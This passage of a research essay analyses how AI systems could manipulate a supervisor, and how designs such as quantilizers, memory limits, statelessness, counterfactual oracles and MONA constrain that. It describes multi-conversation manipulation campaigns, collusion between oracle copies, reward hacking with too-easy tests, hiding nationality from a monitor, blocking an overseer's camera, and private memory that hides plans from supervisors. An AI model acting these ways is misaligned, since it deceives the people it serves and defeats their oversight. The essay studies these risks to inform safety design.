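*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects more broadly that a quantilizer built on a language model is more powerful than the model only to the extent that it chooses outputs the model would rarely produce, and those outputs have the weakest safety guarantee. A reader replied that the relevant comparison is with systems that don't start from imitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that developers would accept limits on how hard a system optimises, because such limits make it worse at everything, including the tasks they want done.

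### Why the guarantee weakens over a conversation

If a quantilizer chooses each message separately, it can make each message ten times as likely. A sequence of three messages can then become 1,000 times as likely, so something people do once in a million conversations could happen once in a thousand. Over 20 messages the limit is 10²⁰, which is too high to offer any protection. Best-of-16 selection has the same problem because its upper limit of 1.84 nats applies to each message, so the limit over ten messages is 18.4 nats.

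This matters because multi-step manipulation does its harm through the combination of messages. An offer of help, a shared secret and a small request may each be innocent, but together they can lead a supervisor to grant something he or she would otherwise have refused. If each message did its own separate harm, this would matter much less, because the expected total would still be at most ten times as high.

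A quantilizer could instead rank plans for the whole conversation and choose from the top tenth. Selection could then make a whole plan at most ten times as likely, rather than each message in it, which restores the limit of ten but makes selection much less useful to the system. The system would also have to predict the supervisor's replies to every plan.

A further problem arises if the starting distribution is a model's imitation of people rather than their actual behaviour. In a situation its training never covered, a good imitator's predictions should be uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions that people would never take. Cohen and colleagues showed that a reward-seeking system can exploit this uncertainty while staying close to the imitator, and that more training data helps only extremely slowly. Their proof concerns a penalty on divergence, but quantilizers have the same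 weakness. If people would threaten a supervisor once in 10,000 such situations and the imitator gives threats a 1% chance, a quantilizer sampling from the top tenth of actions could make threats 10% of the time, which is ten times the imitator's rate and 1,000 times the human rate.

### How much of the range looks into the listener's future

The number of drafts determines how strictly a system selects, but not how far ahead it looks. If the charity's chatbot drafts 16 openings, each with a 0.3 probability of offering help, the probability that at least one offers help is 1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 0.997. A predictor that looks only one reply ahead will still reject such an opening, while one that looks to the end of the conversation will choose it.

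Success-filtered imitation can give a model habits that reflect later reactions without requiring it to predict anything about the person it is talking to. A model asked for a successful conversation must have learned which messages tend to come before success, so it contains at least an implicit model of the listener. Best-of-n selection goes further because it compares messages by their predicted effect on this listener, which is planning even if the drafts are pure imitation. How far ahead it plans depends on the predictor. If the predictor was trained on ratings of single replies, it forecasts only the listener's next reaction, however many drafts it compares.

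## What persistent memory adds to influence over one person

A system that chooses among sixteen drafts needs to predict how a particular listener will react to each. Persistent memory, which is information about past conversations that a system can use in later ones, can help by supplying facts about the listener and a record of what has worked on them. It can also let the system continue a plan from one conversation to the next.

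### Facts, records and threads

Suppose an agent has a note that its supervisor is proud of a project she started. The note is enough for the agent to flatter her by praising the project whenever it comes up, but it only improves the agent's prediction of how she will react next.

A record of what worked contains the supervisor's responses to earlier messages. Suppose there are two ways to word a request. One works on her 60% of the time and the other 20%, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without a record, it succeeds 40% of the time on average. If it remembers one earlier attempt, and repeats that wording after a success or switches after a failure, it succeeds with probability

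0.5 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.48.

With a long record, it would approach 60%. A system gains from this whether it looks only one reply ahead or plans within a conversation.

A thread is information about the plan itself, such as its goal and the steps already taken. Without one, an agent could know its supervisor well but not know that last week's favour was meant to prepare for this week's request. Planned influence across conversations uses all three. The facts and the record help the agent predict reactions, and the thread lets it use earlier messages to prepare for later ones.

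### How assistants remember

A model's weights normally stay fixed between conversations, so memory usually means text that software stores and later adds to the model's input. The simplest form is a set of saved notes, which typically hold preferences and facts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that extract short statements from conversations, such as that the user is vegetarian, and add them to the model's instructions when a new conversation starts.

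Other systems search a larger store and insert only the entries that seem relevant to the current message. A third approach gives the model the old conversations themselves. Some models can take in more than a million words or word fragments at once, enough for a long chat history plus much of a person's online activity. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's search history, and the Meta AI app on their Facebook and Instagram activity.

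Agents that can write files can keep their own notes and reread them when they resume work. These notes are the most likely place for an agent to keep track of an ongoing effort to influence someone, since an agent that works on a project for days needs to know what it has done and what comes next.

By late 2026, memory across conversations was a standard feature of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and developers could add it to other models with ready-made software. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. It is less clear how many of them leave memory switched on.

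### Messages tailored to personal data

Some trials give a model personal data about someone it has never talked to, which tests how much facts about a person help without any earlier conversations. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people had short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of increasing a participant's agreement than a human without it. Without the information, GPT-4 had 22% higher odds than the human, a difference that could be due to chance.

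The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The trial therefore doesn't establish that knowing the listener helped.

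Other results on personalized messages conflict. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to as many as nine personal attributes, and Hackenburg and colleagues found only a very small advantage in later opinion experiments.

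One reason may be that the studies measure different things. Matz and colleagues measured, among other things, how persuasive people found a message and how much they were willing to pay. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality. Someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. In their study of manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of the conflict to different definitions of personalisation, which can mean matching a personality trait or mentioning someone's age and party.

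Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same arguments may work best on nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have modelled the beliefs of narrow demographic groups inaccurately and so tailored its messages badly. Tests on simulated people can hide this kind of error. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which simulations predicted that personalised chatbots would strongly encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, but real people showed no significant change.

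These trials say little about a record of what worked, and nothing about a thread.

### Stored profiles and flattery

The evidence that memory increases flattery is stronger. Jain and colleagues had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked several models for advice on personal disputes, with and without this history. When they condensed the history into a memory profile, undue agreement with the user rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

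Part of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after reading artificial conversations that didn't come from the user. Flattery that reflected the user's politics did depend on such information, and increased only when models could infer the user's views from the history.

Memory can also bring back an opinion the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who once said they had learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. If the user later asks a neutral question about it, the model may treat the old remark as evidence. In one of the paper's tests, adding a misleading memory lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on factual questions from 56% to 40%.

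Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the problem to how software writes the notes. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 1.6% of the time when it could read the full conversation, but 40.2% of the time when it had only notes from a memory system called Mem0.

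For GPT-5.2, the same change raised the rate from 5.7% to 41.2% on moral questions, but only from 1.1% to 3.5% on scientific ones. On the moral questions, Mem0's notes averaged 47 words or word fragments and tended to include the user's claim but not the assistant's correction. When the user had accepted the correction during the conversation, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell to 6.9%.

Pulipaka and colleagues reported much higher figures. Among the 18 models they tested, the median deferred inappropriately to stored beliefs in about 97% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so in 59%. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was bad, so these figures aren't estimates of everyday behaviour.

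Some of this flattery may come from a mistake about what counts as evidence. It can still be worse for the user than ordinary flattery, because someone who has forgotten their earlier remark may take the answer for an independent opinion.

### Closeness and trust over weeks

The trials that isolate memory have found that it has little effect on how attached people grow to a system. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third's received neither. Over the five days, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more competent, at about the same rate in all three groups.

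The number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the chatbot that had memory, although they didn't report being more open. In a final task for all participants, the chatbot suggested uses for a household object. People whose chatbot had memory accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than the group without personalisation did, but perhaps slightly more of its plausible ones. Both differences came from exploratory analyses, so they may not replicate.

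Kirk and colleagues also varied memory in their four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots. People noticed the difference, rating chatbots with memory 84 out of 100 for remembering them and those without it 33. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, whereas a warm style moved it by more than 14. Among chatbots without memory, warm ones seemed more personalised than cold ones.

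Longer studies don't isolate the effect of memory. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and some people may have turned to companions because they were becoming unhappy.

The chatbots in the two controlled trials also had not been given a goal that required something from their users, such as obtaining a permission. They used memory to tailor conversation. Memory could matter much more in a system that used it to pursue such a goal.

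### The experiment that is missing

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of online fraud, is the closest test of planned influence. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and with an AI agent they believed was human. Both partners followed a day-by-day plan for building trust, and the agent kept summaries of earlier days. When each partner finally asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the person. Volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI.

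The summaries therefore gave the agent continuity, but the researchers had written its plan. They didn't test a version without memory, so the result can't show how much the summaries helped. The volunteers also sent most of their messages to the AI, which suggests that its constant attention may explain much of its success.

The system in *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) keeps a much fuller record of what worked. It sells car insurance to 60 simulated customers, who each renew every year for a decade. It stores summaries of past conversations, estimates of each customer's trust and price sensitivity, a running score for each persuasive strategy, the history of concessions, and explanations of why certain replies suited that customer.

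A language model rated how persuasive the replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. When a small model wrote the replies, the full system scored 4.10, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory. But removing any one part of the system lowered the score to 2.6 or less, which is below the score without memory, so these drops can't measure what each part adds. With a stronger model, the full system scored 4.74, and a method that mainly kept a running summary scored 4.68. Even if the record of successful strategies accounts for that whole difference, it added only 0.06 points. The scores also don't show whether a real customer would buy.

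No published trial appears to have tested whether memory makes planned influence over weeks more successful. Such a trial would give the same system the same goal with and without memory and compare how often it succeeds with real people. Ideally, one version would have only facts, another facts and a record, and a third facts, a record and a thread. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 30%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group. Kirk and colleagues' trial was large enough for several such groups, so recruiting enough people is feasible. *Talk2AI* (2026), a set of conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with an AI once a week for four weeks, may help show whether persuasion builds up.

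### What memory is good for

Memory carries risks, but people want it because it is useful. A user with an allergy shouldn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe, and someone with a long illness may not want to retell its history. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people who used a companion agent for 14 days wrote less as time went on but rated its help slightly higher. The context it remembered also helped make its support feel personal to them.

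Accurate memories can correct a model as well as mislead it. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations had been right, the notes led models to correct their answers to 72–87% of the moral questions they had originally got wrong. Filtering memories more strictly can also keep models from using helpful ones. In one of Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, admitting only notes that closely matched the user's question cut inappropriate deference from 88% to 14%, but raised the share of cases in which models failed to make full use of helpful memories from 20% to 97%.

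Memory also helps people hold a system to what it said before. An agent that remembers promising its supervisor a weekly report can keep the promise, and a supervisor who can read the agent's notes can check whether its account of last month has changed. If the agent has noted that its supervisor gives in when rushed, an auditor can find the note and ask why it is there.

This benefit depends on people being able to see and change what the system stores. *Tailored to you* recommends that users be able to find and delete personal information they have shared. Even a complete set of notes may not reveal a plan to manipulate the user, though, because a list of the user's preferences looks the same when the system is only trying to help.

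## Statelessness as a limit on targeted manipulation

If stored notes can help a system manipulate someone, a developer could stop the system from keeping any. A stateless system carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can't learn about a person over time or continue a plan across conversations, so its influence has to succeed within a single conversation. The agent that spent weeks winning over its supervisor would have had to start over in each conversation.

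This argument requires a system that keeps nothing about the user between conversations, but "stateless" often means less than that. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that the word can mean only that a model's weights stay fixed during use, while the product around it still supplies notes about the user. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a comparison of memory designs, applies the word even to systems that search the text of past conversations. A system can still be truly stateless. According to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), the internal state a model builds up while computing typically disappears when the session ends. Keeping it takes extra storage, which a developer can leave out.

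### Testing the argument

A system that forgets between conversations can learn a lot during one. An agent may work on a project for days in a single session, with months of its supervisor's emails in its input. A short exchange can also be enough to identify a susceptible person. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do this without any profile of the person.

The claim about plans has some theoretical support. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proves that an agent that sees only the public transcript can't both keep a secret out of it and stay consistent with one fixed secret. In the paper's example, a model hosts a word-guessing game and has to stick to one word. Because it hasn't stored the word anywhere, at each turn it can only pick a word that fits the guesses so far. An agent that never writes its plan down has similar trouble sticking to it.

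But unlike a hangman word, a plan often isn't arbitrary. If the facts suggest one obvious way to get a permission, a fresh copy of the agent may arrive at it again without having stored anything. Suppose a campaign needs the same approach in five separate conversations. If each copy chooses that approach with probability 0.9, all five will choose it 59% of the time, but if the probability is 0.5, only 3% of the time. Forgetting therefore most disrupts plans that depend on an arbitrary choice or on details of what has already happened.

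Having to succeed within one conversation may not limit a system much either. A threat can work in one message, and the charity's chatbot needed only one conversation to help a visitor and then ask for money. A system also has many conversations, so even a small chance of success in each can add up if failures go unnoticed. If the supervisor does notice, forgetting is a disadvantage, because the system may repeat an attempt that has already exposed it.

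### Where continuity survives

The listener remembers earlier conversations even if the system doesn't. A supervisor who found the agent helpful on Monday is more likely to trust it on Tuesday, and may tell it what happened the day before. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, people felt increasingly understood by a flattering chatbot that had no memory of them.

Documents can also connect conversations. An agent that reads a project file or an email thread may find text that an earlier copy of itself wrote. Deleting the agent's own notes doesn't remove this text, and an organisation can't easily hide it from an agent that needs it for work.

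Training is a third route. If developers train a model's next version on past conversations, that version can learn which messages worked. This mostly preserves knowledge about people in general, so it helps more with tactics that work on many listeners than with manipulating one particular supervisor.

Identical copies of an AI system may act together without communicating, because each can work out what the others will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give an example with oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. Suppose people are confident that a five-bit answer, which allows 32 possibilities, is too short to manipulate them. They want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, so they ask two oracles for five bits each. If they can't check either half until they have both, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. The remedy is to check the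 first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second.

### Memory and horizon

A system can have a short memory and still have a long reward horizon. Suppose that a chatbot without memory can end a conversation with a complete answer, which earns an average rating of 0.5, or leave something unfinished, which earns 0.4. Users come back the next day with probability 0.5 after a complete answer and 0.8 after an unfinished one, and a return visit earns another 0.5. If the reward covers only the first conversation, training favours the complete answer. If it covers both days, the totals are

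- complete answer: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- unfinished answer: 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.80.

Training then favours leaving things unfinished, although the chatbot never recognises a returning user.

An assistant may have years of notes about someone but have been trained only on ratings of single replies. It can use the notes to please that person, but its training did not reward it for giving up approval today to gain influence next month.

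| Memory between conversations | What the reward covers | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate reactions | Flattery, single lies or threats, and unplanned effects that build up in the listener |
| None | Effects over weeks or months | Habits that make many people dependent or trusting, but that the system can't adapt to one person's history |
| Persistent | Immediate reactions | Flattery tailored to the person, and longer plans if instructions or imitation supply them |
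| Persistent | Effects over weeks or months | All of the above, and campaigns adapted to one person |

The reward's horizon also doesn't determine how far ahead the system's own goals extend. Carlsmith argues that developers can give a model long-term goals by training it on long episodes, or on short ones designed to encourage long-term optimisation, and that both methods make the model more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

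A horizon can also lengthen by accident, as happened when Krueger and colleagues added a procedure that kept the most successful learners. Their remedy, context swapping, regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it doesn't benefit from changes it made earlier. A company could similarly rotate its users among competing versions of a chatbot, so that no version benefits from changing its own users. This works only if the groups of users don't influence each other.

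### Services with no history

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a task of limited scope and duration, instead of one agent with broad goals. Fixed copies of a system, without memory, would do these tasks, making each decision without knowing about earlier ones. The limited task removes the reason to influence people for later purposes, and the lack of memory makes a long campaign of manipulation harder.

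This assumes that training produces systems that have no goals beyond their tasks. Drexler expects this because activity unrelated to the task wastes resources, so optimisation would tend to eliminate it. That argument is weaker when influencing the client helps with the task.

Drexler also argues that systems with similar histories and goals can cooperate in a deception more easily than a large, varied group that includes critics, any of which might expose it. An organisation that runs a hundred copies of one model does not get this variety.

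For services that give advice, Drexler suggests scoring a plan by what it would achieve if the client accepted it, rather than by actual results. Suppose a plan would be worth 10 to any client who followed it, and an honest description persuades 30% of clients while an exaggerated one persuades 80%. If developers score the adviser by results, it gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average for the honest description and 8 for the exaggerated one. Under Drexler's scoring, it gets 10 for either, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

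Developers would have to estimate the plan's value independently of who accepts it. If they averaged results only among clients who accepted it, the adviser could improve its score by discouraging clients who would probably do badly. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems that give appealing advice over ones that give good advice.

### Rewards that end before influence can pay

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted an oracle that would be safe even if it were superintelligent, had escape as a goal, and could produce an answer that would persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle usually shuts down with a reward of zero before people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the answer is hidden instead, and an automatic process waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle can't increase its reward by manipulating readers, because it is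 rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. In the researchers' experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecast was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned

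0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

after a public forecast of 6. The network learned to forecast 6, which was right for hidden forecasts and wrong for public ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of public forecasts would do best by saying 10.5, because that forecast would make itself true.

This design removes the incentive to manipulate readers, provided that the oracle can't influence the automatic scoring. It also requires people not to ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer, because the first would then predict a world in which they read the second's answer. The main drawback is that the oracle can answer only questions whose outcomes a machine can check. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useless unless someone will test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which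 the answers go unread only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so people don't have to hide any real answers.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that converses with a human operator in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode. That reward is fixed by the time its words can affect the outside world, so it gains nothing by seeking power there. The agent learns from every earlier episode, so its safety comes from its short horizon rather than from statelessness.

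The agent must also believe that outside events can't affect its reward. It might suspect that its reward is the number stored in the computer, which someone could change after leaving the room. If nobody has ever done so, its experience fits both beliefs equally well. Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little working memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a model that needs five more units than another starts with one hundred-thousandth of the other's weight, other things being equal.

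They prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the agent eventually settles permanently on models in which its outside influence can't affect its current reward. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more working memory than the true one. As preliminary evidence for this assumption, they note that successful programs for larger game-like environments tended to use larger networks. The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes the agent needs, and the agent is far too demanding to run on any real computer.

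Inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to make its answers convincing, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can discover a mistake and return better informed. They also think threats would be weak, since the operator could do nothing after leaving. But an operator who leaves with a false belief may act on it, and the agent has no reason to prevent that.

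### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a method that developers can use with existing language models. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA instead scores each action by

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results.

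The charity's chatbot gets an immediate donation 20% of the time if it asks at once, and never if it helps first. But if the overseer predicts that helping first will lead to a donation 48% of the time, and sets its approval to match, helping scores 0.48 and the chatbot learns to do it. The chatbot would get no credit for raising later donations in a way the overseer hadn't foreseen.

Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent therefore has no reason to influence an overseer now to get a better judgement later. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery.

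The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward when it passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy. Its programs did well on them but badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

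In the second task, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality in ways that a monitor missed. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the original application. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which did about as well as possible without using nationality. The task also shows that a document can provide continuity when a model can see nothing else from an earlier step.

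The third task was a simple simulation in which an agent had to push one block into a hole while monitored by a camera. Agents trained with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two blocks for extra reward, but the MONA agent didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast.

MONA's protection depends on approval not being based on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the final decision and based approval on the result. The model in training then learned to pass nationality to the frozen model. It could influence the decision through that other system without influencing its own future behaviour.

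MONA also can't remove plans that a model learned elsewhere, for example by imitating people. Carlsmith's concern applies because far-sighted approval could teach a model to care about the long term even though each reward covers one step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue aims that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage.

### The cost of forgetting and some middle courses

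Each design gives up something useful. MONA agents will miss good strategies that their overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. They therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems were too weak, and the stakes where they were used too low, to justify it. Systems are now much more capable, so that judgement may no longer hold.

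Giving up memory has a different drawback, which is that an agent loses track of earlier work. In *Fidelity Before Structure*, the best system without a maintained memory store scored 43.9% on recall from long conversations. Two systems with such stores scored 74.0% and 92.3%, as reported by their makers, who ran the tests themselves. The system without a store could still search old text, so one that remembered nothing would probably do worse. On a long project, an agent without memory would need its supervisor to repeat every decision.

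Developers could limit an agent's memory to its task, so that it keeps notes about the project but not about the supervisor's moods or habits. The boundary won't always be clear, because "she rejected the budget on Friday" is a fact about both the project and the supervisor. A company could also have a fresh copy of the agent request permissions, using the relevant facts but not the history of the working agent's dealings with the supervisor. This makes it harder to tailor a request to the supervisor, as long as the working agent doesn't write it.

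Another option is to delete the AI's memories after a fixed time, though the supervisor would still remember their interactions. A week might be long enough for many tasks but too short for a slow campaign of manipulation. Any new note or summary would have to keep the deletion date of the information it contains, or that information would be kept past that date.

Developers can limit the horizon in a similar way. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts rewards for only a chosen number of steps. In the camera task, a longer horizon generally improved performance but made cheating more likely. When approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though some horizons still gave good results without cheating. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately.

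Letting people inspect the agent's memory keeps the agent most useful, but it helps only if they can read everything the agent stores. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* recommends giving agents a private working memory for tasks that require a secret. That would let a model host Hangman properly, but if the supervisor couldn't read the private memory, the agent could also use it to continue a plan out of the supervisor's sight.
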